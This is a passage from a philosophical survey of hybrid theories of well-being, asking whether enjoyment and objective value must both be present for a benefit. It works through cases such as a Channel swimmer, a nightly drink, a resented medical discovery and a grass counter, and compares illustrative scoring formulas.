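Fanciullo (2020) points out in *Reviving Hedonism* that Woodard's formula leaves open what the benefit consists in. It could be the crossing, which counts only if she enjoys it; the pleasure, which counts only if she takes it in something good; or both, each of which counts only because of the other. Kagan also mentions these three possibilities.

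The choice affects how strange the long gap seems. If the benefit is the pleasure, she becomes better off at 60, and the only worry is whether a faded memory still connects her to the swim in the right way. If the benefit is the crossing, her delight at 60 makes something that happened 35 years earlier good for her. People say "it was worth it after all" about their youth, so perhaps this is acceptable. But it means that when she was 40, nobody could have known whether the crossing had benefited her, because that depended on whether she would find the logbook.

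Fanciullo also objects that identifying the benefit with the crossing makes the crossing's value to the swimmer mysterious. On that reading, pleasure isn't part of what is good for her, yet the crossing does her no good until she enjoys it, even though the crossing itself is the same either way. He concedes that a claim can be true even if we have no explanation for it. A defender can reply that being good *for someone* is a relation between a thing and a person, so it's not surprising that it depends on facts about the person, as anyone who accepts a resonance constraint already believes.

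Fanciullo rejects all three readings. One of the theories he develops instead, objective hedonism, gives up joint necessity. It holds that all enjoyment is good for a person, but that enjoying something worthwhile contributes more to their well-being.

### A guitar-maker who is proud of his work

According to the abstract of Kagan's article, how much a person benefits depends on three things: how much pleasure she takes in a good, how valuable it is, and how fully she possesses it. A woman who swims one leg of a relay would presumably possess the crossing less fully than one who swims it alone.

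Haybron (2023) describes a case that makes it harder to decide how much weight the value of the good should have. Andreas builds guitars that come as close to perfection as anyone's. He is proud of them and, on reflection, glad of the path he took. But the work was taxing, and he thinks he would have been better off building merely excellent guitars for a larger firm nearby.

Andreas's pride in his achievement is close to what Adams's swimmer feels, so he too enjoys something excellent. Kagan could agree that this pride benefits him, and add that the easier job would have left him more time and energy to enjoy other good things. But this reply works only if the quality of the guitars doesn't add too much to that benefit. If enjoying a near-perfect guitar benefits its maker many times more than enjoying an excellent one, then Andreas made the better choice for himself, and he is wrong to think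 it was a sacrifice. It seems more likely that he is right, and that he gave up some of his own good to make something beautiful.

### Pursuing, loving and appreciating

Raz holds that well-being consists mainly in succeeding, through one's own efforts, in worthwhile goals, by which he means long-term projects, relationships, ambitions and commitments. If swimming the Channel was such a goal for the swimmer, she is better off for reaching France, even if she feels flat when she gets there and never savours the crossing. Raz also gives some weight to bodily needs, so the cold may reduce her well-being.

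Raz has a reason for joining the two conditions, and Kagan's account seems to lack one. People pursue goals because they think them worthwhile. If the icicle man believes his project is worth his winters and it isn't, he has failed by a standard he accepted when he took it up. Woodard, who suggests this reading, cautions that Raz never quite claims that success in a worthless goal is worth nothing. The explanation works less well for pleasure, since someone can enjoy a warm bath without believing anything about its value.

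In a 1994 essay, Kraut held that a good life requires loving something that is worth loving and being related to it in the right way. Woodard thinks that "loving" here covers a range of attitudes, including desire. On this view, much depends on why the swimmer made the crossing. If she loves swimming or the sea, then crossing the Channel is surely one of the right ways to be related to it, and the cold doesn't matter much. If she loves being talked about, the crossing only gives her something that may not be worth loving. By 2007 Kraut no longer thought that fulfilling a desire was any part of what makes a thing good for someone. Fanciullo counts him at that point among the defenders of the view that well-being is enjoying what is good, and reports that he had abandoned that view too by 2018.

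Darwall holds that the major source of human good is activity that involves "the appreciation of worth and merit". On this view, the swimmer would need to appreciate the worth of the swim as she swims. She can do this even if she is cold and frightened and, in the seventh hour, wishes it were over. But if she swims in a daze and sees the point only afterwards, the activity that benefits her may be looking back on the swim rather than the swim itself.

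Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, is less particular about which attitude is needed. She thinks that achievements, relationships and beauty have value in a person's life whatever that person thinks of them, but add to her well-being only if she enjoys them, finds them fulfilling or favours them in some other way. Badhwar is mainly interested in whole lives, and defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, which requires thinking for oneself about important matters and trying to see them truthfully. She could therefore learn little from a single crossing about how well off the swimmer is. She also thinks that good values give a person well-being only if she takes joy in them, whereas someone with bad values lacks well-being whether or not he enjoys them.

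### Meaning

Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life is often grouped with these theories because it has the same structure. She holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person engrossed in something worthless doesn't get meaning from it, and neither does someone bored by a worthy project.

But Wolf is explaining only one element of a good life, and she thinks attraction and worth each have some value without the other. She can therefore accept something like joint necessity for meaning while rejecting it for well-being. A holiday spent eating well and sleeping late could be good for the swimmer without adding any meaning to her life.

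Wolf's attraction also involves *active* engagement in projects. If the swimmer was gripped by her training and the crossing, they could give her life meaning despite the discomfort. Savouring the crossing years later is enough for Adams, but it seems a poor example of what Wolf has in mind unless it is part of a continuing involvement, such as coaching other swimmers.

### A life in touch with the good

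Some philosophers agree that a good life connects a person with things of value, but doubt that the connection has to be an attitude. Lovett and Riedener, in *The Good Life as the Life in Touch with the Good*, think that enjoying or appreciating the good is too passive. They argue that Leonardo benefited from painting the *Last Supper* in a way that nobody, including Leonardo, can benefit just by appreciating it. The same worry arises if the swimmer's brother watches from the escort boat and enjoys the crossing as much as she does. Hurka notes that Kagan is attracted to the idea that the goods people enjoy can include things outside their own lives, such as other people's knowledge. On that view, the brother might seem to benefit as much as the swimmer. Kagan could answer that she possesses the achievement more fully, but then doing it matters as well as enjoying it.

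Lovett and Riedener propose that the connection is *manifestation*, the relation between a disposition and what happens when something triggers it. Petrol is disposed to burn when lit, so the fire manifests its flammability. That flammability may also help put an arsonist in prison, but his imprisonment doesn't manifest it. They reject a merely causal connection because it would include too much. Someone in ancient Rome might have caused a chariot accident at which two of Leonardo's ancestors met, but he isn't better off because of the *Last Supper*.

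On the Contact Account, a person benefits whenever something good is manifest in her life, or something in her life is manifest in something good. Contact with bad things harms her in the same way. Her well-being is the sum of the value of each thing multiplied by how intimately she is in contact with it, where bad things have negative value. A play's writer and lead actor is more intimately in contact with its value than someone who watches it.

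Their example is a hard mountain hike, where the hiker's perseverance is manifest in her completing the route. By the same reasoning, the swimmer's endurance is manifest in her reaching France, and she benefits from the crossing whatever she feels about it. Savouring it would put her in contact with its value in a further way. Woodard might still call the theory a hybrid, since the benefit depends on both the value of the thing and how intimate her contact with it is, but neither factor has to be a favouring attitude.

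The theory's drawback is that it violates the resonance constraint. Lovett and Riedener imagine a stranger who heroically rescues an infant from a fire. Nobody ever tells the child, but Lovett and Riedener think that having been the object of the stranger's virtue is good for the child in itself. The rescue was clearly good for the child as a means to staying alive, but it is much less obvious that the stranger's heroism adds something more. Many people who agree about Leonardo will disagree about this.

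### Three swimmers

The theories more or less agree about Adams's swimmer, so we need other cases to tell them apart. The table adds a woman who dreamed of the crossing for years and felt nothing once she had done it, and another who swam only to win a bet, cared nothing for the sport, and now loves to look back on the crossing. Each cell shows whether the crossing is good in itself for that swimmer, assuming it is an objectively good thing to have done.

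| | Cold at the time, savours it now | Dreamed of it for years, feels nothing now | Did it for a bet, savours it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Kagan: enjoying it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raz: succeeding in a worthwhile goal | Yes, if it was a goal of hers | Yes | Probably not |
| Kraut in 1994: loving what is worth loving | Yes, if she loves swimming | Yes, if she loves swimming | Not unless she comes to love it |
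| Darwall: appreciating its worth in doing it | If she did so in the water | If she did so in the water | Probably not |
| Badhwar: any favouring attitude | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Lovett and Riedener: contact with its value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The woman who feels nothing is a problem for Adams and Kagan, because she did what she had most wanted to do, it was worth doing, and she did it well. Kagan can allow that her life is better for it, but it is odd to add that she herself is no better off. The woman who made the bet is a problem for Raz, because she takes real joy in something she did, and it seems to benefit her even though swimming the Channel was never her goal in the relevant sense.

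Badhwar can give a sympathetic answer about both women because she accepts several attitudes. But a theorist who does this needs to say which attitudes count and what they have in common. Ann's dutiful attendance at meetings suggests that having a motive is not enough.

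## A pleasant bedtime drink and an unwanted achievement: must both conditions be met?

Hooker imagines a man, Ajay, who has had some success in goals worth pursuing. Ajay discovers a drink, and from then on he savours a glass every night before bed. Hooker thinks this raises Ajay's well-being, "admittedly only a little". The drink doesn't help Ajay with any of his goals, and enjoying it is no achievement, so the gain seems to come from the pleasure alone. If so, joint necessity is false, because Ajay benefits from enjoying something that isn't objectively good.

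A good can also come without enjoyment. Suppose Marta's parents push her into medicine, and after years of difficult work she finds a treatment for a rare blood disease. She wanted to build boats, and she resents her career, including the discovery. On Hooker's view, a real achievement still adds something to her well-being. He counts her resentment as a separate loss, which may be larger than the gain. If he is right about both Ajay and Marta, neither condition is necessary for a benefit.

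### Is the drink part of Ajay's life?

Hooker is objecting to Raz, who anticipated the objection. Raz thinks his life is no better or more successful because he enjoys the sun on a beach or notices a pretty rose. It would be different for a beach bum or a flower lover, because the pleasure fits in with things they care about and make room for. Raz accepts that a stray pleasure is valuable as a pleasure, but says it has "no bearing on my life as a whole".

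This may let Raz count the drink as a benefit, since a man who pours himself the same glass every night and looks forward to it has become a drink lover in a small way. Hooker's other version of the case is harder for Raz. There, Ajay starts to have very pleasant dreams, which he does nothing to bring about and which are not part of any project of his. He still seems slightly better off.

Raz also seems to have changed the question from whether seeing a rose makes him a little better off to whether it makes his life more successful. These are the same question only if well-being is success, which is the point in dispute. Hooker agrees that pleasures matter more when they fit a person's projects. He even suggests that no amount of stray pleasure would be worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods, but stray pleasure can still be a minor benefit.

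### Does Marta gain anything?

Hooker supports the other half of his view with the example of a woman who for years resents a relationship she didn't choose. Late in life she sees that it was a blessing, perhaps the only significant good she ever had. She may then think that she was better off all along than she realised. Hooker argues that if this thought is true, it was true before it occurred to her, and would have been true even if she had died without having it.

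The story is moving, but it persuades largely because she changes her mind. Adams can count the relationship as good for her because she savours it in the end, as his swimmer savours the crossing. If she had died before then, Railton could still say that she would have valued it had she seen it clearly, since the story shows that she would have. Hooker has refuted the claim that a person must favour a good at the time or know that she has it. Marta's case is a cleaner test, provided we add that nothing she could learn would make her glad of her career, and intuitions about it are weaker. Many people will say that the treatment was wonderful for her patients but did not benefit her.

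Raz would probably agree with them, though he thinks a person can benefit from an activity without reflecting on it and approving of it, as long as she pursues it wholeheartedly. That rules out resentment, pathological self-doubt and self-hatred. So a doctor who never asked herself whether she liked medicine could benefit from her discovery, but Marta couldn't.

Hooker has a test that might help here, although he uses it to decide whether a morally good life is in itself good for the person living it. He asks whether we feel sympathy for someone who lacks the thing in question. Suppose a second reluctant doctor resents her career as much as Marta does but discovers nothing. Many people would feel a bit sorrier for her than for Marta, since she went through all that and has nothing to show for it. This is some evidence that the discovery benefited Marta. It isn't strong evidence, because "nothing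 to show for it" may only mean that the second doctor's sacrifice did nobody any good.

### Denying that they benefit

A defender of joint necessity can deny that Marta gains anything. Woodard admits that this reply may seem flat-footed, but points out that hedonists deny it too, and that philosophers don't usually treat unenjoyed achievements as a decisive objection to hedonism. Someone might answer that the hedonist's position is more stable, because hedonists think achievements never benefit anyone in themselves, while the hybrid theorist thinks they do when people enjoy them. Woodard replies that the hybrid position looks unstable only if we forget that it takes both conditions to be necessary. He seems right, since an achievement can contribute to a benefit without being enough to produce it alone.

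The reply is harder to defend in Ajay's case. Hedonists would readily agree with Hooker about the drink, so the hybrid theorist can't cite them in support. Woodard suggests comparing a life that contains many pleasures in worthless things, and nothing else of value, with a life that is otherwise the same but has no pleasure at all. It is very hard to believe that the two are equally good for the people living them. Joint necessity therefore requires two denials, and people who find one of them easy, such as hedonists, often find the other absurd.

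### A good life and a well-off person

A subtler reply about Marta draws on Kagan's distinction between how good a person's life is and how well off she is. He suspects that a life like hers may be going fairly well, although "she herself is not particularly well off". On this view, people who think there is something good about Marta's career are right, but they mistake the goodness of her life for her being well off. Heathwood (2010) similarly writes that it is easy to confuse what is good for a person with what is simply good, because it is usually a good thing when someone gets something that is good for her.

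Woodard worries that the objector may insist that her intuition really is about well-being, and it isn't obvious how anyone could show her otherwise. One way to test this is to remove the other values from the example. Suppose that if Marta hadn't found the treatment, a colleague would have found it the same week, so the patients would have done just as well, and Marta would have been exactly as unhappy. Would her sister, thinking only of Marta, have any reason to be glad that it was Marta who found it? Someone who answers yes seems to have a view about Marta's own good that Kagan's distinction doesn't explain away, while someone who answers no can accept Kagan's explanation.

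Whether or not the distinction helps with Marta, it doesn't help with Ajay. The drink does little for the quality of his life as a whole, yet he seems better off for it.

### Something good in the glass

Adams and Kagan can instead question whether Ajay is enjoying something worthless. Adams suspects that there is "relatively little enjoyment that is not enjoyment of excellence". He thinks physical pleasure is normally enjoyment of healthy life, which is itself excellent. Kagan makes the stronger suggestion that every sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. If that is right, Ajay meets both conditions when he savours his drink.

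The suggestion is ingenious but fits badly with the rest of Kagan's view. The swimmer's pleasure had to be pleasure *in* the crossing, not pleasure produced by a drug. Ajay is attending to the taste of the drink, so counting his pleasure as pleasure in his body makes the link between a pleasure and its object very loose. The suggestion also makes the objective condition almost redundant. If all sensory pleasures have the same worthy object, one drink can benefit Ajay more than another only by being more enjoyable, so the theory gives the same results about drinks as hedonism.

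It also does not cover every pleasure. Woodard mentions the pleasure someone might take in counting grains of sand. Ajay's dreams may be another example, since he might be enjoying a conversation with an old friend in them.

### People who seem not to want what is good

A parallel reply about Marta would be that she does want her achievement, despite appearances. Lauinger (2013) takes roughly this approach in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. The objection is that hybrid theories make health or friendship good for a person only if she happens to want it. Lauinger answers that people don't just happen to want such things. We would look for an explanation if someone didn't want friendship, but not if she did.

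Lauinger's own theory has a list of basic goods: accomplishment, health, friendship, knowledge, aesthetic experience and pleasure. A thing is part of someone's well-being if it is an instance of one of these and she wants either the thing itself or that kind of good. A song she has never heard of can therefore be good for her, provided she wants aesthetic experience. By wanting something, Lauinger means being motivated to bring it about for its own sake, and he thinks people can have such a desire without feeling it. He infers these desires from what people do. If a man goes to a museum to see beautiful paintings and later flies to the mountains to see the view, the best explanation of both trips is that he wants to experience beauty.

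When a person seems to lack one of these desires, Lauinger looks for something that could be outweighing it. An extreme introvert may want friends but be afraid of getting hurt, or unwilling to disturb her routines. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish things but want even more to avoid pain, and expect to fail anyway. By the same reasoning, Marta resents her parents' pressure and never having built boats, but she still wants accomplishment as such, so her discovery benefits her. Ajay's drink benefits him too, since pleasure is on the list and he presumably wants it. Lauinger can therefore agree with Hooker about both cases and keep both conditions.

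This is the most successful of the replies, but it succeeds by making the subjective condition very easy to meet. Ann's aunt would welcome the claim that Ann has a built-in desire for accomplishment, even one she may never feel. And if nearly everyone wants everything on the list, Lauinger's theory has the same implications as an ordinary list theory for nearly everyone, so ordinary cases can't show that wanting these things is what makes them good for people. Lauinger acknowledges this closeness, calling his theory "about as close as a view of well-being can be to objectivism" without being a version of it.

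The exceptions therefore matter. Lauinger sets aside any example that we have no good evidence could occur in a world like ours, but he accepts that some severely autistic people may have no appreciable desire for friendship. He concludes that friendship is no part of their well-being, because they can't take in the friendship that others offer, and nobody benefits from a good she can't engage in. His evidence is a psychologist's description of young autistic children who seem indifferent to their parents, which is weak evidence of what they want. He also quotes the autistic writer Donna Williams, who sometimes turned down invitations out of fear but told her doctor that she wanted to make real friendships. Even if he is right about the children, his argument depends on what they can do, not on what they want. A list theorist can agree that nobody benefits from a friendship she can't take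 part in, and still hold that friendship is good for everyone who can.

### Letting each condition count alone

Woodard thinks hybrid theorists may do better to give up joint necessity and let each factor count for something by itself, and for more when the other is present. He illustrates this with two graphs, on which enjoyment and goodness each run from 0 to 3, and gives no formula. The formula and scores here are made up to show how such a theory could work. Write E for how much a person enjoys something and G for how good it is. Let her enjoyment contribute E + ¼EG, and let the goodness of the thing contribute G + ¼EG. Her gain in well-being is then:

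(E + ¼EG) + (G + ¼EG) = E + G + ½EG

This "amplifying formula", in which each factor amplifies the other, is a milder version of the weaker hybrid in the table that introduced joint necessity. A negative E stands for resentment.

| | Joint necessity: E × G | Simple addition: E + G | Amplifying: E + G + ½EG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay's drink (E = 2, G = 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| An achievement that leaves its owner cold (E = 0, G = 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
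| The same achievement, enjoyed (E = 2, G = 3) | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| The same achievement, resented (E = −2, G = 3) | −6 | 1 | −2 |

The amplifying formula agrees with Hooker, who simply adds up the goods, in the top two rows. They differ on the enjoyed achievement, where the amplifying formula gives 8, which is 3 more than the drink and the unenjoyed achievement combined. Woodard observes that Parfit conflated the assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of what its parts contribute with the assumption that what each part contributes doesn't depend on the rest. The amplifying formula is consistent with the first, since it adds two contributions, but not with the second, since each contribution changes with the other factor.

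Hooker accepts that the ideal is wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. Simple addition can explain why, because a life with both goods scores higher than a life with one. To distinguish his view from Woodard's, we need to compare two people who have the same amounts of both goods. Suppose Ajay makes Marta's discovery and feels nothing about it, but enjoys his drink, while Beth makes the same discovery and takes as much pleasure in it as Ajay takes in the drink. By simple addition they are equally well off, with 5 each. By the amplifying formula Ajay has 5 and Beth has 8. Most people will probably think Beth is better off. Hooker could say that Beth must also understand her discovery better, which would be a further good on his list, but we can suppose that Ajay understands it just as well and is not moved by it.

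Under the amplifying formula, as under the earlier, weaker hybrid, a large enough worthless pleasure contributes more to well-being than Beth's achievement, unless a theorist adds Hooker's limit on such pleasures as a separate rule.

The bottom row shows how simple formulas can go wrong. Multiplying gives Marta −6, and the greater her discovery, the lower her score, which implies that a trivial discovery would have been better for her. The amplifying formula gives her −2, the same score her resentment would produce if the discovery were worthless. With any stronger resentment, a better discovery would again make her worse off. Hooker's method of counting the gain and loss separately gives a more believable score of 1. Multiplying also implies, oddly, that hating something bad is a benefit, since two negative numbers make a positive one.

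Woodard notes that theories can agree about what benefits people and still disagree about what harms them, so a hybrid theorist needs a separate account of harm. Sarch (2012), in *Multi-Component Theories of Well-Being and Their Structure*, argues that the mathematically simplest theory of this partly objective kind fails, and prefers a more complicated one that he calls the Discount/Inflation Theory. Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, drops the requirement that both conditions be met because it excludes too many benefits, but recognises that a theory with more sources of benefit may also have more sources of harm. She therefore gives weight to the order of events in a life, so that later well-being can reduce the effect of earlier suffering. On a theory like hers, the woman who finally sees her resented relationship as a blessing gains a late pleasure,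 and her years of resentment may also count for less.

### Miles Davis or Madonna

Giving up joint necessity doesn't settle whether a theory will override a person's tastes, as Heathwood's example of the friend and the two concerts shows. The friend would enjoy Madonna more, but Davis's music is supposed to deserve enjoyment more. The Davis concert might have E = 1 and G = 4, and the Madonna concert E = 3 and G = 1. These numbers are also made up, and nobody knows how to measure such a G.

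| | Davis (E = 1, G = 4) | Madonna (E = 3, G = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| E × G | 4 | 3 |
| E² × G | 4 | 9 |
| E + G | 5 | 4 |
| E + G + ½EG | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2E + G + ½EG | 8 | 8.5 |

The formulas E × G and E² × G both satisfy joint necessity, since each gives zero when either factor is zero. Yet the friend benefits more from the Davis ticket on E × G and more from the Madonna ticket on E² × G. On the amplifying formula, which gave the better answer about Ajay, the Davis ticket is better until we double the weight of enjoyment. Which ticket is better for her depends on how heavily a theory weighs enjoyment against worth, and the label "hybrid" doesn't specify that. Woodard concludes that we should be suspicious of any claim that all hybrid theories solve a certain problem or share a certain defect.

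The formulas also require different amounts of information. With E × G or E² × G, only the ratios matter. In this case, the friend would enjoy Madonna three times as much as Davis, and Davis deserves enjoyment four times as much as Madonna. Doubling every G would not change the ranking. The formulas that add E to G require a common unit, so someone has to specify how much enjoyment is worth as much as a given amount of musical merit. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use such a theory, and Hooker's simple addition has the same problem.

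Even a theory that weighs enjoyment heavily will sometimes favour the option a person enjoys less. Suppose the friend would enjoy Davis more than we thought, so that E = 2 for Davis and still 3 for Madonna. Then E² × G gives 16 for Davis and 9 for Madonna, although he would enjoy Madonna 50% more. Heathwood would presumably object to this too, but the objection is weaker here, because it isn't strange to think that a friend might benefit more from a slightly less enjoyable evening with much better music.

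The weights needn't be the same for everyone, either. Woodard describes a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins that combines two subjective factors, how a person feels and what she would prefer if she were informed. Her informed preferences normally take priority, but her feelings do if they are so bad that they distort her judgment, as when depression convinces her that everything in her life is worthless. Similarly, a theorist who cares about the quality of music could let Davis's merits count for a lot when the friend is well but hardly at all when she is miserable.

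## A man who counts blades of grass: can liking something make it good for a person?

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns money by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought that people generally get more enjoyment from activities that demand more skill and finer discriminations, which is why they tend to prefer chess to draughts. The grass counter is an exception. Rawls says that we would first look for another explanation of his behaviour, such as neurosis. But if it really is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, Rawls concludes that his good is a life in which counting grass has an especially prominent place. Philosophers usually mention the grass counter as someone who gets exactly what he wants and is no better off for it, but Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and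 Well-Being*, points out that Rawls was making the opposite point.

Ajay's bedtime drink suggested that a person can benefit a little from enjoying something of no particular worth. This is harder to believe when the thing enjoyed is a man's main occupation. If the grass counter does benefit, we still need to know whether only his pleasure is good for him, or whether liking the counting makes the counting itself good for him.

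### Pleasure, desire and mistakes

The icicle man is a harder case than the grass counter. The grass counter enjoys himself, so Hooker can simply say that the pleasure benefits him. In Woodard's version, the icicle man takes no pleasure in his project, so if he gains anything when the icicles fall, it is only because he wants them to fall. Kraut, in *Desire and the Human Good*, objects that desire theorists are too accepting of whatever desires people happen to have.

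Some people want worthless things by mistake. Raz imagines that Jane goes to art school because she thinks it worthwhile, when she has no good reason to go. He thinks succeeding there would add nothing to her well-being, because she wants to go only if it is worthwhile. The icicle man would be in Jane's position if he believed his project was important. But he, like the grass counter, might want to do what he does the way someone wants peppermint ice cream, without any view about its importance.

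Bruckner, who defends a desire theory, thinks that such men can benefit only if they can explain what they see in the thing they want, in a way that people who don't share the desire can understand. The icicle man might love the sound of the crash, or find the project challenging in the way bowlers find bowling challenging. The grass counter might find counting as soothing as a walk on the beach. Bruckner applies the same test to ordinary desires. If a woman watches the sunset every evening and can say only that she was brought up to do it, he doubts that watching it is good for her.

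A referee for Bruckner's article objected that we can understand that counting grass soothes the man and still think it a waste of time, so making the activity understandable doesn't answer the complaint. Bruckner replies that an activity isn't pointless if its point is delight or aesthetic experience, and that anyone who starts from the premise that counting grass is worthless has assumed what they need to prove.

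This is a fair reply, but the answers Bruckner gives the two men mention pleasure, beauty and challenge, which arguably belong on an objective list. An icicle man who loves the crash is no longer the joyless man in Woodard's version. Bruckner's test therefore shows how an odd project can have more in its favor than we assumed. It doesn't show whether an attitude can make something good for a person when nothing else counts in its favor.

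### Responding to value and creating it

The philosophers Steven Wall and David Sobel think liking something can make it good for a person. They first distinguish two ways an attitude might contribute to a person's well-being.

Someone who loves a Vermeer is responding to qualities the painting already has. Her love is *warranted*, meaning that the painting deserves it, and it may well be good for her to love the painting and not merely to see it. But the benefit depends on the painting's merit. Wall and Sobel compare such attitudes to the moon, which adds light, but only by reflecting the sun's.

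Peppermint doesn't merit being preferred to vanilla, but it would be odd to call the preference an error. Wall and Sobel call attitudes like this *warrantless*, in contrast to *unwarranted* attitudes, which respond to something's value in the wrong way, as when someone delights in another person's suffering. If getting peppermint benefits a person because she likes it, her liking has created a benefit that the flavour's own value doesn't explain.

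In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) hold that a theory has a subjective part only if it allows warrantless attitudes to create benefits. A theory can limit this power and still be partly subjective, for example by holding that getting what one likes is always beneficial except when it is immoral. Wall and Sobel call this the Revised Euthyphronic View, after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. On their account, a subjectivist about well-being thinks that at least some of the things people like are good for them because they like them.

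A theory is more commonly called subjective if it makes a person's good depend on her attitudes, but this definition is unclear. In the earlier *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, Sobel considered a theory on which attitudes matter in some contexts and are irrelevant in others. This theory is objective if "subjective" means that nothing is good for a person without a favouring attitude, but subjective if the word means that a person's good depends on her mind. The Revised Euthyphronic View avoids this problem by focusing on what the attitudes do in the contexts where they matter.

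### Is enjoying the good a hybrid theory?

By this test, the view that well-being is enjoying what is good has no subjective part. The Channel swimmer's pleasure benefits her only because the crossing warrants it. An objective-list theorist could put warranted enjoyment on the list, add that other goods are worth little or nothing without it, and reach the same verdicts as Kagan.

Kagan objected that, on a purely objective theory, someone could be extremely well off while miserable and indifferent to everything in his life. If an objective theorist can avoid this result just by adding warranted enjoyment, the worry about alienation gives her no reason to adopt a hybrid theory.

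Hurka had reached a similar conclusion the year before Wall and Sobel published theirs. He argues from fitting attitudes that aren't pleasant, such as a swimmer's misery at giving up or a person's shame at her own malicious desire. If these add value as enjoying a poem does, then the value comes from the fit, not the pleasantness. Whether an attitude fits is an objective matter, so Hurka calls the hybrid "objective-objective".

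A hybrid theorist could give a subjective feature some role by insisting that only pleasant attitudes produce the extra value. Hurka doubts that the theorist could explain why. Two things are plausibly worth more together than apart only if they are significantly related. A poem merits enjoyment, so a reader's enjoyment of it is fitting, but the mere pleasantness of that enjoyment has no special connection with the poem.

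Hurka also doubts that the parts are worth as little alone as strict hybrid theorists say. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf purely for money. Woods loves walking down the fairways in the sunshine, but he would love it just as much if he were paid to count the blades of grass on them. Theorists who accept joint necessity must say that his life would be no worse if he counted grass instead. Hurka thinks it would be considerably worse, because the golf is excellent whether or not Woods cares about its excellence. He also thinks the fitting pleasure has some value of its own. Aristotle presumably enjoyed what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion. He didn't have that knowledge, but his pleasure was of a kind that fits knowledge, and Hurka sees no reason to deny that it was significantly good.

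It is less clear that it was good *for Aristotle*. The reviewer of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that you may be right to feel compassion for people who are suffering, but it does not follow that feeling it is in your interest. Discussing a related worry about enjoyment, Wall and Sobel suggest that if you were advising a friend purely for her own sake, you would want her to love worthwhile parts of her life rather than worthless ones. That seems right, but it helps Hurka less with the shame. Few people would wish a friend more shame for her own sake, even fitting shame, unless they hoped it would change her.

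### From flavours to icicles

Wall and Sobel think that enjoying the good is one way to benefit, but that a theory of well-being must also account for matters of taste. People benefit from tastes, colours, sounds and textures that they happen to like, although nothing about these sensations makes them worth liking. For example, someone who likes peppermint isn't more perceptive than someone who likes vanilla.

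Someone might object that enjoying the good also leaves room for personal differences. One person loves philosophy, another loves building houses for the homeless, and each benefits from what she loves. Wall and Sobel reply that, on this view, failing to love the most lovable things must be a limitation, like colour-blindness in front of a beautiful painting, whereas being indifferent to peppermint is not.

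Parfit granted part of this in his later book *On What Matters*. He thought that we have no reasons for our "likings", his term for our attitudes to present sensations, but that these likings can give us reasons to act. He denied that desires can do the same. Wall and Sobel ask what justifies the difference. The best answer they can find is that someone who likes a sensation while having it can't be misinformed about it, and that nothing of objective value counts against liking it. But a desire can meet these conditions too, since someone may know exactly what he wants and there may be nothing bad about it. They conclude that such desires can also make things good for people.

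Parfit argued, roughly, that either all desires give reasons or none do. Since a desire to be in agony in the future gives us no reason to bring the agony about, he concluded that no desires give reasons. Wall and Sobel answer that this works only against a pure subjectivist, who has to treat all desires of the same kind alike. A hybrid theorist can say that the badness of agony prevents that desire from giving a reason, while a desire for peppermint still gives one.

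They apply this to the grass counter by again imagining a good adviser. If a man is going to count grass anyway, and whether he likes it has no further effects, they think the adviser would prefer, for his sake, that he wanted or liked to do it. This doesn't mean she would recommend counting grass as an occupation, since he could be doing something more valuable.

The example is persuasive if the man enjoys counting, but less so if he only wants to do it. We may prefer that people get what they want because frustration is unpleasant. Once we set this aside, it is not obvious that a man who wants to knock down icicles, but doesn't enjoy it, gains anything by doing so. Wall and Sobel think it arbitrary to hold that people benefit from sensations they favour but not from other things they favour. Pallies offers a view between Parfit's and theirs. He holds that if a person takes pleasure in something,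 that thing is good for her, in addition to the pleasure itself. On this view, counting grass is good for the man who enjoys it, but we have no reason to think that knocking down icicles is good for a man who doesn't enjoy it.

The argument from taste also depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a felt quality, the peppermint is just a means to a pleasant feeling, and the person's liking creates no value. Broi (2026) sets out the usual reply in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*. If an experience is pleasant only because the person wants it, only her wanting it can explain its value, so its value is subjective. As Broi notes, felt-quality theorists will deny that wanting an experience is what makes it pleasant.

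He offers a new version meant to work against them as well. Even if pleasure feels a certain way, it is plausible that this feeling reduces to some physical state or to that state's function, and that the state essentially motivates us, partly to continue and repeat the pleasure itself. The value of pleasure would then still depend on our motivation. Broi thinks the most promising way to resist this argument may be to deny that pleasure and its value reduce to anything else, which is controversial. It may be easier to accept that pleasure always motivates us but doubt that this is what makes it good. Similarly, a headache motivates people to take painkillers, but it seems bad because of how it hurts.

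### Resonance as a source of benefit

Wall and Sobel call their theory a robust hybrid because neither the subjective nor the objective part is confined to a minor role. Warrantless attitudes can create benefits, at least where they don't conflict with objective values, and objective goods can benefit people who don't care about them. Playing the violin, for example, can refine a person's ear, develop her talents and lead to real achievements. Wall and Sobel think these things benefit her even if she doesn't enjoy playing and considers it a poor use of her time.

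They also consider a child whose parents will make her do something she doesn't love. They think it is better for her if the activity is worthwhile, even if she never comes to appreciate it. This seems true of most real children, but violin lessons, for example, also teach concentration and may earn the child a scholarship. Setting these advantages aside takes some effort, and the judgment is less secure once we do, as it was with Marta's medical discovery.

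By allowing such benefits, Wall and Sobel reject the resonance constraint. They defend this by comparing it with a claim they call the Betterness Constraint:

If a person values A more than B for its own sake, B cannot contribute more than A to her well-being in itself.

The Betterness Constraint seems about as attractive as the resonance constraint. If it is alienating to tell Ann that a job she feels nothing for is good for her, it should also be alienating to tell someone that the Davis concert would be better for him when he cares more about Madonna. But hybrid theorists can't accept the Betterness Constraint, because objective value could then make a difference only between things a person values equally. Wall and Sobel argue that, since hybrid theorists override people's attitudes here, they have no good reason to treat the resonance constraint as inviolable.

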